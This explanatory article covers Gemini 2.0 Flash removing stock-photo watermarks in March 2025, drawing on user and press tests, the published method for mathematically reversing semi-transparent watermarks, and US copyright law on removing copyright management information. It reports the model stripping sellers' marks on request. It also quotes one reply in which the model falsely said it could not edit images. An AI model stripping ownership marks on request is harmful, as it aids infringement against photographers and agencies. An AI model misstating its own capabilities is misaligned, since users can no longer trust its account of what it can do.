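# Watermark removal by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash image model, March 2025

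## The model, the watermarks and the first reports

On 12 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of its language models, that could make pictures and edit ones people uploaded. The user typed a request and the model returned a new picture. Within days people on X and Reddit were sharing stock photographs from which the model had removed the visible watermark. Sellers such as Getty Images and Shutterstock lay these logos or text over preview pictures to stop people using them as finished images without a licence. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported on the posts on 16 March, and other outlets followed over the next two days.

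### How stock agencies sell pictures

A customer who downloads a photograph from a stock-photo agency buys a licence to use it, not the file itself, according to Getty Images' *Help center*. The agency's licence agreement describes three kinds. With a royalty-free licence, the most common, the customer pays once, at a price based on file size, and can then use the picture worldwide and indefinitely. Rights-managed and rights-ready licences cover specific uses, and the price depends on factors such as the picture's size and placement, how long it runs and in which countries. Very few uses are free. According to the *Help center*, customers must pay for uses ranging from advertisements and product packaging to personal use, but non-commercial websites can embed more than 70 million of the agency's photographs at no charge.

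Buyers want to try a picture in a layout before they pay for it, but a preview clear enough to judge is often good enough to use without paying. Agencies therefore offer a comp (short for "composite"), a free trial copy with limits on its use. Getty's agreement lets a customer use one for up to 30 days, for tests or samples only. An older Getty Images page, *License information*, listed the typical purposes as a closer look at the image or a mock-up to show a client, and ruled out any final project, internal or external. These terms don't stop people who are willing to break them, so agencies also watermark the previews. Dissolve explains in *Watermarked comps* that it watermarks trial copies to protect its contributors' work, and that customers can download a clean copy once they have bought the licence.

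A watermark can also show viewers where to license an image. When Getty redesigned its watermark some years ago, Plagiarism Today's article *Getty Images Changes Watermark, Tries to Change Image* judged the old one fairly effective against unauthorised reuse but little help to anyone who wanted to license the picture, because Getty's library is so large. The new one included a short web address. Removing such a mark therefore removes both an obstacle to free use and the pointer to the seller.

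The preview system was already insecure before March 2025. A healing brush in ordinary photo software removes most watermarks, as Digital Camera World's *AI could be stealing your photos in more ways than one* noted, and some programs are made only to remove them. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper from the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called visible watermarks "ineffective in the age of deep learning" and cited 2017 work by Dekel and colleagues. The preview system presumably worked as well as it did because removing a mark cleanly took some skill or time, and most businesses found it less trouble to buy a licence.

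### What Google released on 12 March

Google had shown the feature three months earlier. On 11 December 2024, Basu Mallick and Korevec announced Gemini 2.0 Flash in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers*. The model could generate images natively, producing the picture itself instead of passing a text prompt to a separate image generator. It could also edit images over several turns of conversation, each building on the last picture. Only early testers could use image generation then. The stable version of 2.0 Flash, released on 5 February 2025, produced only text, according to Google's release notes for the Gemini API, the interface through which programmers call the models from their own software.

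In March, Google released the image-generating version to everyone else. Kampf and Brichtova (2025), in *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*, made it available as gemini-2.0-flash-exp through the API and in Google AI Studio, the company's free web tool for trying its models, in every region where AI Studio was available. They demonstrated illustrated stories, conversational editing, legible text and realistic images that draw on general knowledge, such as the steps of a recipe. They asked for feedback to help them finish a "production-ready version". Their post does not mention watermarks.

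Google described this as a release for developers, but anyone with an ordinary Google account could register for AI Studio, as TechRadar noted in *Worryingly, Google Gemini's new AI image generation features can be used to ...*. On release day, Li explained in *You can now test Gemini 2.0 Flash's native image output* that users could select the model from the preview section of the menu and set the output format to images and text, subject to a daily limit. Android Authority's *Gemini's image generator seems to excel at removing watermarks* (2025) reports that the model was labelled "experimental" and "not for production use".

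The consumer Gemini app, by contrast, passed requests for pictures to Imagen 3, a dedicated text-to-image model that Google had added to the app on 9 October 2024 and upgraded on 3 February 2025. Both dates come from Google's *Release updates*, the app's public change log, which does not list native image generation among the features up to 18 March.

This makes a large difference to editing. If a language model passes a description to a separate generator, the generator draws a new picture from the description and loses any detail it leaves out. A native model takes in the uploaded picture and the typed request together, so it can keep most of the picture. 9to5Google (2025) showed the difference on 7 May 2025, when native editing of uploaded photos reached the Gemini app. In its example, the old method returned a picture with a different dog, background and clouds, while the new one kept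 the dog, trees and sky and changed only the grass, to blue.

TechRadar wrote that Imagen 3 "will not remove watermarks from images if asked", and suspected that AI Studio lacked some of the app's safeguards against prohibited requests, such as trained refusals or filters. That may well be right, but the app's behaviour in March is weak evidence that Google had guarded it against watermark removal in particular, because a generator that works from a text prompt has no photograph to edit.

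Gemini 2.0 Flash itself performed the watermark removals that users posted. Android Authority reported that the new feature "fully utilizes" Imagen 3, but Google's documents contradict this. Kampf and Brichtova told developers that they could now add text and image generation "with just a single model". Google's API guide of April 2025, whose Japanese edition is *画像を生成する* ("Generate images"), presents Gemini 2.0 Flash and Imagen 3 as alternatives that programmers call with separate commands. It recommends Gemini for conversational editing and for pictures that depend on context, and Imagen 3 where image quality comes first or for a few specialised jobs such as changing the background of a product shot. Jindal's *Google Outpaces OpenAI with Native Image Generation in Gemini 2.0 Flash* had also reported that the feature was "fully native Gemini" and did not use Imagen 3.

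Google later gave the image version of Gemini 2.0 Flash its own model code, gemini-2.0-flash-exp-image-generation. In November 2025, Google announced that it would shut the model down on the 14th of that month, so nobody can now repeat the March tests on the same system.

### From the release to the first press report

Early excitement on X was about editing in general. A post of 12 March, which Digital Camera World reproduced, praised the ability to request changes to a picture "without completely regenerating" it. By 14 March people were trying subjects that image generators often block. One user posted a photo of a desk beside a version with Elon Musk sitting at it. The watermark post that received the most press coverage appeared on 15 March. Its author announced a "new skill unlocked" and called the model "really awesome at removing watermarks". Both TechRadar and Digital Camera World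 embedded the post.

The Reddit user xXLeoXxOne posted examples to r/singularity, a forum about advanced AI, in a post titled "Gemini is pretty good in removing watermarks". *Foreign netizens discovered that Google Gemini 2.0 Flash can remove image watermarks* (Rocky, 2025) identifies three test pictures, one by the professional photographer Nate Zeman, one from Shutterstock and one from iStock, which belongs to Getty. Rocky, writing on 18 March, dates the post only to "a few days ago". The post must be older than TechCrunch's report, because Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* credits TechCrunch with spotting it first. Zeman saw people using his photograph this way and replied on X on 16 March, unimpressed, that parts of his watermark were still showing.

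TechCrunch published the same day, and other outlets repeated much of what it had found. Digital Camera World credits TechCrunch with first noticing the Reddit posts, and Android Central repeats TechCrunch's caveat that the model had trouble with some semi-transparent marks and with marks that cover much of the picture. Sherrer (2025), in *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos*, quotes a Google spokesperson's statement to TechCrunch that using Google's AI tools to infringe copyright violates the company's terms of service.

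The headlines of 17 and 18 March make the evidence look broader than it was, because several articles relied on the same few pictures. Android Central and Rocky both used the xXLeoXxOne post, as did Tom's Hardware's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is reportedly capable of removing watermarks*, which got the story through the German site ComputerBase. The articles that led with X instead relied on the same post of 15 March. Some of these outlets also tried the model themselves, with mixed success.

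Users also reported that the model made pictures of celebrities and copyrighted characters, and Android Authority wrote that it had "zero qualms" about either. That was too strong for celebrities at least, since TechRadar got erratic results and frequent refusals, though Tom's Hardware did obtain a celebrity's likeness. The comparison with the consumer app is more useful here than for watermarks, because a generator can draw a famous face without an uploaded photograph. When Imagen 3 arrived, Android Central's *Gemini image generation gets a major upgrade* reported that Google had barred it from making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people in the app. Judging by what users posted, that restriction was either missing or unreliable in AI Studio.

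### The marks that the model added

When Gemini 2.0 Flash removed a seller's watermark from a picture in AI Studio, the result carried two Google marks, a small visible Gemini logo in a corner and an invisible watermark called SynthID. According to Google's API guide, reproduced in English in Apidog's *Generate images using Gemini*, every generated image contains SynthID, and images made in AI Studio also have a visible watermark. Pictures requested through the API therefore carried only SynthID, so someone who wrote a short program to strip watermarks from a folder of previews would have received files with no visible Google mark.

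Descriptions of the Gemini mark vary. TechRadar, Android Central and Sherrer all placed it at the bottom left, but TechRadar saw a star logo and Sherrer a small blue diamond. A reply on Google's developer forum, apparently from staff, places a "star like shape" at the lower right. Google may have moved the mark, which was easy to overlook. The forum reply was to Guy_Kingston, who in *Generated watermarks* had described his AI Studio pictures as clean.

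SynthID is a watermark in an image's pixels that the eye cannot see but software can detect, as Google DeepMind's *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* explains. It is placed there because the usual alternative is fragile. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, stores that information as metadata attached to the picture, and *SynthID-Image* notes that anyone can remove the metadata. Basu Mallick and Korevec had promised in December 2024 that all of the model's image output would carry SynthID. The watermark is useful only to people with a detector, however. On 20 November 2025, Kohli and Richardson's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced a check in the app for whether Google's AI had made or edited a picture.

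Several outlets confused the two watermarks. Gizmodo, in *Google's New AI Model Can Remove Watermarks From Images*, described a single watermark that the model adds to show viewers that a picture is not genuine. That fits the Gemini mark but not SynthID, which viewers cannot see. Google made a similar mistake in the Japanese edition of its API guide, which described AI Studio's visible mark as invisible.

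Both marks identify a picture as made or altered by Google's AI, but unlike the watermark they replace, neither names the photographer or the agency. Gizmodo found this funny, calling it an "allegory of AI itself", in which the AI strips someone's proof of ownership and then signs the result. In August 2026 Google let Gemini users switch off the visible signature, except in countries whose law requires it, while SynthID stayed in place, as TechRadar reported in *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark*.

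## What users and journalists found when they tried it

Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the visible watermark from some pictures and failed on others, and it often changed parts of a picture that the watermark did not touch. The hands-on evidence from March 2025 is users' posts and tests by five writers, most of whom describe only one or two pictures. TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and Rocky, of the Taiwanese site KOCPC, tried the model after seeing users' examples. In *Google's New AI Removes Watermarks*, the designer Rachel (2025) tested it on a picture she had permission to use. Pastor's *Google's New AI Model Is a Great Yet Problematic Tool*, written for the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes several attempts.

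| Who tried it | Picture | Watermark | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| xXLeoXxOne (Reddit) | A Nate Zeman photograph, a Shutterstock picture and an iStock picture of a deer | Removed, at least at first sight | Many small differences; the deer looked artificial |
| TechRadar | One watermarked picture | Removed | Slight loss of quality |
| Rachel | A picture to which she had added a very simple mark | Removed | None reported |
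| Pastor, first test | A picture to which he had added a mark | Still there | A different face; a small object missing |
| Pastor, later test | A watermarked picture that he had cropped | Removed | Bracelets and a pendant missing |
| Tom's Hardware | The pictures from the Reddit post | Still there | None, because the model returned no edited picture |
| Rocky | A picture with Chinese text | Still there | Chinese characters unreadable |

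### The pictures and the results

Android Central described xXLeoXxOne's results as clearer pictures without watermarks. Rocky looked more closely and found many subtle differences from the originals. In the iStock picture, the colour tone had shifted and the deer looked computer-generated. Digital Camera World reported that other users' screenshots included pictures on which the watermark repeated several times. Agencies repeat watermarks so that nobody can simply crop them out.

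Zeman replied on X with a crude verdict on the picture's overall look, then complained that parts of his watermark were still showing. The three test pictures were on Reddit, so he may have been judging a different output from the one in that post. He also knew what his watermark looked like and where it sat, which a casual viewer would not. Even so, his reply suggests that some removals that looked clean on a phone screen were incomplete.

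TechRadar found the removal easy and was more worried by how good the result was than by its flaws. Rachel reported that her mark disappeared in seconds. She called the model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a different version, but she probably used the image-generation model, since her instructions to readers point to it. She also warned that the intricate watermarks of Getty Images, Shutterstock and other sellers were at risk. Her test on one very simple mark is poor evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

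Pastor gives the most detail about what went wrong. In his first watermark test, the watermark stayed, but the girl in the picture got a different face and a small pink ice cream cone vanished from the bottom right corner. Earlier, when he had asked the model to make the girl's hair blonde, it did so but also changed her features completely. In a later test, he cropped a watermarked picture before uploading it, and the model removed the watermark. Cropping may have helped by leaving less of the watermark to remove, but he also used a different picture, so the two tests don't show whether it did.

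Tom's Hardware saw a different kind of failure. The model returned no picture, only the sentence "Unfortunately, I cannot directly edit images." That was false, because conversational editing worked in the same tool when Tom's Hardware asked for a celebrity. Language models' statements about their own abilities are often unreliable, so this one is not evidence that the model couldn't make the edit. The reply could have come from a trained refusal, chance variation between attempts, or a change Google had made since the Reddit post. Rocky mentions other users who got much the same reply.

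Rocky's own attempt produced a new picture, but the watermark was still on it and the Chinese characters had turned into nonsense. He concluded that Chinese text was "out of the question for now", but one attempt is weak evidence for that, and he does not say whether the characters belonged to the watermark or to the picture beneath. Still, the March model does seem to have been weak at text. When Google released an updated version on 7 May, *Create and edit images with Gemini 2.0 in preview* (Kampf, 2025) listed more accurate text among the improvements over the experimental version.

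### How often it worked

The model could remove watermarks, and one genuine example is enough to show it. TechRadar, Rachel and Pastor each got it to remove one, using different pictures, so the evidence doesn't depend on a single Reddit user who might have faked a before-and-after pair.

The success rate is much harder to estimate. People tend to post results that surprise them, and failed removals were not surprising in the week after the release, so users' posts probably overrepresent successes. The writers' tests suffer less from this bias, but there are very few of them. Excluding Tom's Hardware, where the model returned no picture, the writers describe five individual attempts, three of which succeeded. These were not a random sample of the watermarked pictures people might upload, because each writer chose the picture and two of the five watermarks were home-made. Even if the sample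 had been random, the results would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, at the 95% confidence level.

The writers also judged success differently. Pastor called the method effective even though the jewellery had disappeared, while Zeman treated leftover traces of his mark as a failure. Only Rachel and Pastor added watermarks to clean pictures, so only they could compare the output with the original. A tester who uses a preview from an agency's website can see that the watermark is gone, but can't check whether the repaired area matches what was underneath.

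BGR's *Gemini makes stealing pictures easier than ever by removing watermarks* (2025) called the results impressive, even on photos with many watermarks, but its writer admitted that he had not reproduced them. TechCrunch reported that the model struggled with semi-transparent and very large watermarks. Android Authority and Sherrer mention the same weakness but describe no test of it, so the three reports should count as one. The model must have been able to handle some heavily marked images, since users' screenshots show watermarks removed from pictures that were covered in them.

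The model may have changed between tests. Google could alter an experimental release at any time, and an X user reported on 17 March that the model now refused. By May it had certainly changed. Kampf reported better visual quality and "significantly reduced filter block rates" in the new version. The reduced block rates also mean that the experimental version's filters had been blocking more requests than Google wanted, which could explain some of the erratic behaviour testers saw.

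### Reversing a semi-transparent watermark

Software can remove a watermark in several quite different ways, and the differences explain much of what the testers saw. The most exact method applies to semi-transparent marks, which agencies favour because buyers can still see the picture through them. Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, a paper from Google's own research division, give the formula by which an agency's software blends such a mark with a photograph:

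J = aW + (1 − a)I

Here, I is the brightness of a pixel in the original photograph, W is the brightness of the watermark at the same point, and J is the brightness of that point in the public preview. The opacity, a, runs from 0, where the mark is invisible, to 1, where it hides the photograph completely.

Take a fairly dark pixel with I = 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), under a white watermark with W = 255 and an opacity of 0.3. The mark contributes 0.3 × 255 = 76.5 and the photograph contributes 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the preview shows 146.5. The original brightness has not gone anywhere. Anyone who knows a and W can subtract the mark's share and scale up what remains:

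I = (J − aW) / (1 − a) = (146.5 − 76.5) / 0.7 = 100

Image files normally store whole numbers, so the preview would hold 146 or 147 and the answer would be off by less than one level.

The calculation needs accurate values. If someone misjudged the opacity as 0.35, the same pixel would come out at about 88, and the outline of the watermark would appear as a darker patch. Dekel and colleagues found that errors of as little as two brightness levels in the estimated watermark could leave visible traces. Denser marks also leave less of the photograph in the preview. At an opacity of 0.9, dividing by 1 − a multiplies any error in J by ten, and at 1 the formula fails because the preview contains nothing of the photograph at that point.

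Outsiders don't know the opacity, a, or the watermark, W, and can't work them out from one preview. A colour picture gives three equations per pixel, one per colour channel, but there are seven unknowns: three for the photograph, three for the watermark and one for the opacity. Dekel and colleagues got round this by noticing that agencies put the same mark on millions of previews. Fifty pictures with the same watermark give 150 equations and 154 unknowns at each pixel. The gap stays at four however many pictures one adds, but it becomes small enough relative to the number of equations for general assumptions about what photographs look like to make up the difference.

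Their software first looks for edges that appear in the same place in many of the pictures. The photographs' own edges fall in different places, so taking the median across the collection cancels most of them and leaves the outline of the watermark. The software uses this outline to locate the mark in every picture, and then refines the estimate. Very dark patches help it find the opacity, because where I is close to zero, nearly all the brightness comes from the mark. Finally, it adjusts the watermark, the opacity and the clean pictures together until blending them with the formula reproduces the previews as closely as possible.

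The researchers tried the method on previews from Adobe Stock, 123RF, Can Stock Photo and Fotolia, in collections of 285 to 3,000 images, and estimated watermark opacities from 0.17 to 0.45. A few hundred pictures were enough for the software to learn an agency's watermark, and it then took between 1.5 seconds and a minute to remove the mark from a picture. The result matched the real photograph except for small errors, but was no larger than the preview.

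As a defence, the same team advised agencies to warp the watermark slightly and at random on each picture, which forces the software to work out a separate distortion every time (Dekel and Rubinstein, 2017, *Making Visible Watermarks More Effective*). Moving the mark or slightly varying its opacity did not help. Warping by at most one pixel reduced the similarity between the recovered and original pictures from 36.2 to 31.2 decibels for one test logo, but only from 32.7 to 32.1 for another, on a standard scale where higher means more similar. The researchers put more weight on the visible traces left in the recovered pictures.

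### Filling in and redrawing

Where a watermark is opaque, software has to generate a replacement for what lies underneath. Inpainting fills a missing or covered part of a picture with plausible content based on its surroundings. It needs only one picture and can do well on a patch of sky or grass, but if the mark covers an earring, nothing in the rest of the picture shows that the earring was there. According to Dekel and colleagues, older inpainting methods also needed a person to mark the area by hand and could not handle large watermarks. In 2017 Dekel and Rubinstein still described automatic removal from a single picture as extremely difficult, and estimated that a Photoshop expert might need several minutes for one image.

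Gemini 2.0 Flash removed watermarks using only a single picture and a typed request. Rocky concluded that the model redrew the entire image, which would explain why details far from the watermark changed. The colours of the deer picture shifted, and an ice cream cone disappeared from the corner of Pastor's picture. These changes are hard to explain if the model repaired only the marked area. Android Authority and Sherrer, however, both described it as filling the gaps left by the watermark, which sounds like inpainting.

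*GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a comparison of image models published the following month, found the same behaviour in edits unrelated to watermarks. Asked to change the colour of a chair, OpenAI's GPT-4o changed only the colour, while Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes altered the chair's shape or moved it. In another edit, Gemini removed a decorative panel and erased other objects along with it. Both models drifted further from the original as the number of edits grew, Gemini more so. A second pass to clear up the traces that Zeman noticed would therefore probably have made the copy less faithful.

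The failures, like the side effects, happen because the model redraws the picture. To keep the picture recognisable, it has to reproduce most of the upload, and the upload includes the watermark. If the model does not separate the watermark from the scene, it will redraw all or part of the watermark, as Pastor and Rocky saw.

It may also explain why Gemini had trouble with semi-transparent marks. A faint watermark is easy for the method of Dekel and colleagues, because most of the brightness in the preview still comes from the photograph, but harder for a system that has to recognise the mark in a single picture. *DiffDecompose* (2025), a paper on separating semi-transparent layers, used marks that covered more of the picture and had an opacity below 0.25, to provide a harder test than existing watermark collections. Gemini reportedly failed on much the same kind of mark, large and faint.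 If TechCrunch's observation was right, it is another sign that the model was not reversing the blending formula. The warping defence would probably have done little against Gemini, since a model that redraws the scene does not need the watermark's exact shape.

Someone who removed a watermark with Gemini in March 2025 got a close imitation of the photograph. This was often good enough for a blog post or a slide, where nobody would compare it with the original. It was much less useful to a buyer who needed a particular person's face or an accurate picture of a product. The output also complicates the copyright question, because it is a new picture that closely follows someone else's.

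## The copyright criticism and the law

Photography and technology writers complained mainly about how easy removal had become. Removing a watermark used to take software and some practice, but now took only a free account and a typed sentence. BGR noted that users no longer had to learn a new skill, and called the feature "a lawsuit waiting to happen". The Phoblographer, a photography site, expected it to hurt stock photographers' income and wanted strict rules for a tool that anyone could use free. It noted that Anthropic's Claude refused to remove watermarks, so Google could presumably have trained its own model to refuse.

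According to both articles, Reddit users replied that Photoshop and other programs could already remove watermarks. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Gemini makes removal easier. Easier removal could reduce agencies' sales even though nobody had gained a new ability. Neither article gives figures for lost sales.

A picture is still under copyright after its watermark is removed, and publishing a preview without a licence is infringement with or without the mark. The removal harms the owner in practice because a clean copy on a company's website looks licensed, whereas a watermarked preview is obviously unpaid for. Other people may also copy the clean version without knowing whom to ask for permission. The Phoblographer advised photographers to rely on metadata and digital signatures. Metadata in the photographer's own file could help prove ownership, but Gemini returned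 a new file, which might not contain it.

Neither article quotes Getty Images, Shutterstock or a photographers' association. The copyright complaint came from commentators, and Nate Zeman's reply on X was mostly about the quality of the result.

### Is removing a watermark illegal?

The Phoblographer told readers that removing a watermark without the creator's permission is illegal in the United States. That is right for the typical case but leaves out the law's requirements about intent and knowledge. The rule comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 and is in Title 17, § 1202 of the U.S. Code. Section 1202(b) prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI) without authority from the copyright owner or the law, if they know that this "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". In a civil case, reasonable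 grounds to know are enough. The same subsection covers people who distribute copies knowing that someone has removed the CMI.

These rules apply only if a watermark counts as copyright management information (CMI). The definition includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the terms for using it, and symbols or links that refer to such information. A photographer's name across a picture clearly qualifies. An agency's logo is less certain, because contributors own the copyright in many of the pictures agencies sell, but it may qualify as a symbol that refers to the owner or the licence terms. The short web address in Getty's redesigned watermark makes that watermark more likely to qualify. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, held in a dispute over web links that a URL can be CMI if it clearly conveys the kind of information the statute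 lists. The word "sample" on its own would presumably not qualify.

The person must also have acted intentionally and without authority. Anyone who types "remove the watermark" intends to remove it, and a botched attempt is no defence because the statute covers altering CMI as well as removing it. Authority separates the journalists' tests from the misuse they were writing about. Rachel had permission to use her picture and had added the mark herself, so her test broke no rule. A photographer who has lost the original of a marked picture could also lawfully remove the mark.

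Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. The person must know that they are removing the information and must also know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help an infringement. Lawyers call this requirement "double scienter", from the legal term for a guilty state of mind. In a brief for a case about AI coding tools, OpenAI (2025) cited a 2018 appeals court decision, *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, to support this strict reading.

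Someone who removes a watermark to publish a picture without paying for it will usually meet that test. The law firm Finnegan (2020) describes a case in which BuzzFeed ran a photograph with a false credit in place of the photographer's. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the false credit concealed BuzzFeed's infringement because it implied that BuzzFeed had permission. The photographer won damages for both the infringement and the removal of his credit.

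The rule also doesn't cover removing a watermark from a photograph that is out of copyright, because there is no infringement to assist. It may not cover removals for fair use either, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a judge of the Northern District of California reasoned that a person can't intend to assist infringement if they believe the use is fair and it actually is.

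Someone who removed the watermark from a preview image out of curiosity and never shared the result might also escape a lawsuit, because a plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, trial judges in New York have disagreed, in suits over AI training data, about whether removing copyright management information (CMI) is enough. One held that removal without distribution causes no injury that a court can remedy, while another held that it harms the author's property right even if no third party sees the result.

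### What three pictures could cost

Suppose a shop owner strips the marks from three previews and puts the pictures on the shop's website. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17, § 1203*, anyone injured by the removal can sue and may choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of a financial loss, instead of actual damages. The range is $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. If the court counts one violation per picture, the shop owner owes:

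- at least 3 × $2,500 = $7,500
- at most 3 × $25,000 = $75,000

The copyright owner could instead claim their actual loss plus any further profit the shop made from the violation. For three small website pictures, that would often come to less than $7,500, so most plaintiffs would take the statutory sum. The court can also award legal fees. It can reduce the damages, even to nothing, if the violator proves they had no reason to believe they were breaking the law, but someone who had asked a model to erase an agency's name would find that difficult to prove. If the shop owner committed another violation within three years of a final judgment, the court could triple the new award, to as much as $225,000 for another three pictures.

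These sums grow quickly when removal is automated. By the same count, a person who ran a script over 1,000 previews would face at least $2.5 million. *Section 1202(b) and AI*, a student article by Crusey in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, makes the same point about AI developers, whom plaintiffs accuse of stripping CMI from millions of works.

The maximum damages for a single § 1202 violation are $25,000, less than the $30,000 per work that OpenAI's brief gives for ordinary copyright infringement, although the brief describes § 1202 damages as the greater of the two. Section 1202 still has a practical advantage for photographers, who can claim damages under it without having registered the copyright. Statutory damages for infringement require registration. A photographer with thousands of unregistered pictures in an agency's catalogue may therefore have a stronger claim over the missing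 watermark than over the copying.

Criminal penalties also exist, but only for people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. For a first offence the maximum is a $500,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. Users who posted before-and-after pictures to show off a new model are unlikely to face these penalties.

### Does a redrawn picture count?

Gemini 2.0 Flash probably redrew the whole image, so a defendant could argue that nobody removed the watermark. The marked preview is still intact on the user's computer, and the model produced a second picture that never had a mark.

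Courts have considered a similar argument in lawsuits against AI developers. Several trial judges required plaintiffs to show an "identical" copy, one that matched the original except for the missing CMI. According to Sterne Kessler, the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* dismissed artists' § 1202(b) claims in 2024 because the generated images were not identical to their work. OpenAI defended the requirement as a rule of thumb, arguing that someone who deletes CMI from an existing work usually leaves the rest alone, while a newly made work usually differs in other ways too. The plaintiffs in OpenAI's own case objected that a defendant could then escape liability by deleting one word along with the CMI.

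The Ninth Circuit decided that case in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, an opinion filed on 16 September 2026. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding tools Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced their open-source code without the authors' names and licence terms. The judges let them bring the claim but agreed with the trial court that it failed. They held that the tools did not take CMI off a copy of an existing work, but "create new works that never contained that information". The programmers also argued that the companies removed CMI while preparing training data, but the court declined to consider this because the programmers had not raised it in time.

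According to the ruling's central passage, quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), plaintiffs have to allege that copyright management information (CMI) was removed or altered "from copies of existing protected works". The mere absence of CMI from a "similar or derivative work" is not enough without facts that show a removal. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief on the defendants' side, called the decision a victory but acknowledged that a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Bersh's view in *Beyond Infringement* (2026), published six months earlier, that § 1202 requires anyone who copies a work to copy its CMI too.

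A defendant in a Gemini case would quote the phrase about new works and point to side effects of redrawing, such as the changed face in Pastor's first test. The phrase "derivative work" would also help the defendant, because it could describe a picture that a model has redrawn from a photograph.

The photographer probably has the better argument. The programmers could only compare Copilot's output with code in its training data, whereas the Gemini user uploaded a particular watermarked copy and asked the model to remove the mark, and that request is direct evidence of removal. Photo software also saves a new file after an edit, so if a new file were enough to avoid § 1202(b), the rule would hardly apply to digital pictures. Still, neither *Andersen* nor *GitHub* involved an editor working on an uploaded picture, so a court could disagree, especially if the output differed greatly from the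 original.

Even then, the user could be liable for copyright infringement. OpenAI accepts in its brief that a new work can infringe copyright without violating § 1202(b). For example, a photographer could sue for infringement over a redrawn photograph that closely follows the original.

### Could Google be liable?

Most of the argument so far concerns the user, who chose the picture, asked for the removal and decided what to do with the result. Anyone bringing a claim against Google would first have to show that Google "removed" the mark. It supports such a claim that Google's model did the work on Google's servers and the user contributed one sentence, but the model removed the mark only because the user asked.

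The Ninth Circuit faced a comparable question in August 2026, when it lifted Amazon's preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which had barred the company's AI agent from using Amazon's website on customers' behalf. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that, in the judges' view, it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. Google could argue by analogy that the user removed the watermark. But the case was about computer-access law, and deciding who accessed a website is quite different from deciding who altered a picture.

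Google would also need the required knowledge, which is difficult to prove against a company that processes pictures automatically, as in the recent Second Circuit case *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* Shutterstock is one of the agencies whose watermarks Gemini users removed. Hundreds of Elliott McGucken's photographs appeared on its site between 2018 and 2022 after three contributors uploaded them without his consent, and Shutterstock licensed many of them to customers. McGucken sued for infringement, and also over CMI because Shutterstock had removed metadata from some of the files and put its own watermark on the pictures.

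On 10 February 2026 the court rejected the CMI claims for lack of evidence that Shutterstock had the necessary knowledge or intent, according to Stanford Fair Use's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* Shutterstock watermarked every picture on its site, and IP Update explains that this did not show it had knowingly attached false information to McGucken's pictures to help infringement. The infringement claims went back to the trial court, which must decide, among other things, how much control Shutterstock had over what contributors did.

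Google could make much the same defence, since no employee needed to look at the pictures from which users removed watermarks. The defence is weaker for Google because a user who asks for the removal of a Getty watermark puts the purpose in writing, in a form that software could detect, whereas a contributor who uploads a stolen photograph doesn't announce the theft. Google also knew about the problem in general by 16 March, when it responded to TechCrunch's questions, so a plaintiff would have a stronger case over a watermark removed after that date. Google could still reply that some requests are lawful and that it couldn't have known which ones would lead to infringement.

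*McGucken* also bears on the marks that Google added, because § 1202(a) forbids providing false CMI knowingly and with intent to assist or conceal infringement. Google marked AI Studio's pictures automatically, whether or not the user had removed anything, just as Shutterstock had watermarked every image on its site. A court would be unlikely to infer that intent from this practice.

Getty's own lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, also concerns false copyright management information. Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. The generator sometimes added a Getty watermark to the pictures it produced, whereas Gemini removed existing watermarks. At a hearing in April 2026, Stability argued that it had not intended the watermarks to induce infringement (Daily Journal, *Stability AI challenges Getty copyright claim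 over watermark intent standard*, 2026).

Judge Trina Thompson let most of Getty's lawsuit against Stability proceed on 23 April. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) lists copyright and trademark infringement, unfair competition and trademark dilution among the surviving claims. The ruling gives Getty little help with a complaint about watermark removal, because these claims are different from a § 1202(b) claim and a judge at that stage decides only whether the allegations would be sufficient if true.

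A photographer might instead try to hold Google responsible for its users' infringement. The Supreme Court made that much harder on 25 March 2026, in a case that Sony and other music companies had brought against Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers accused of piracy. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records a 9–0 decision for Cox, with two justices agreeing only with the result. The opinion, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, makes a provider liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, but not merely by showing that the provider knew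 some customers infringed.

Google looks fairly safe under this test. Its launch post did not promote watermark removal, and people have many lawful reasons to edit pictures. A company that advertised a one-click tool for removing watermarks from Getty previews would face a much greater risk of liability. In *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, the law firm Knobbe Martens expects the decision to matter for generative AI services too.

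However, Cox only carried its customers' data, while Google's model produced the cleaned picture. A photographer could therefore argue that Google made the infringing copy itself, and the *Cox* test for contributing to someone else's infringement would not settle that claim. The decision also concerned copyright infringement, not § 1202, so it is still unclear how far it protects a company whose users remove CMI.

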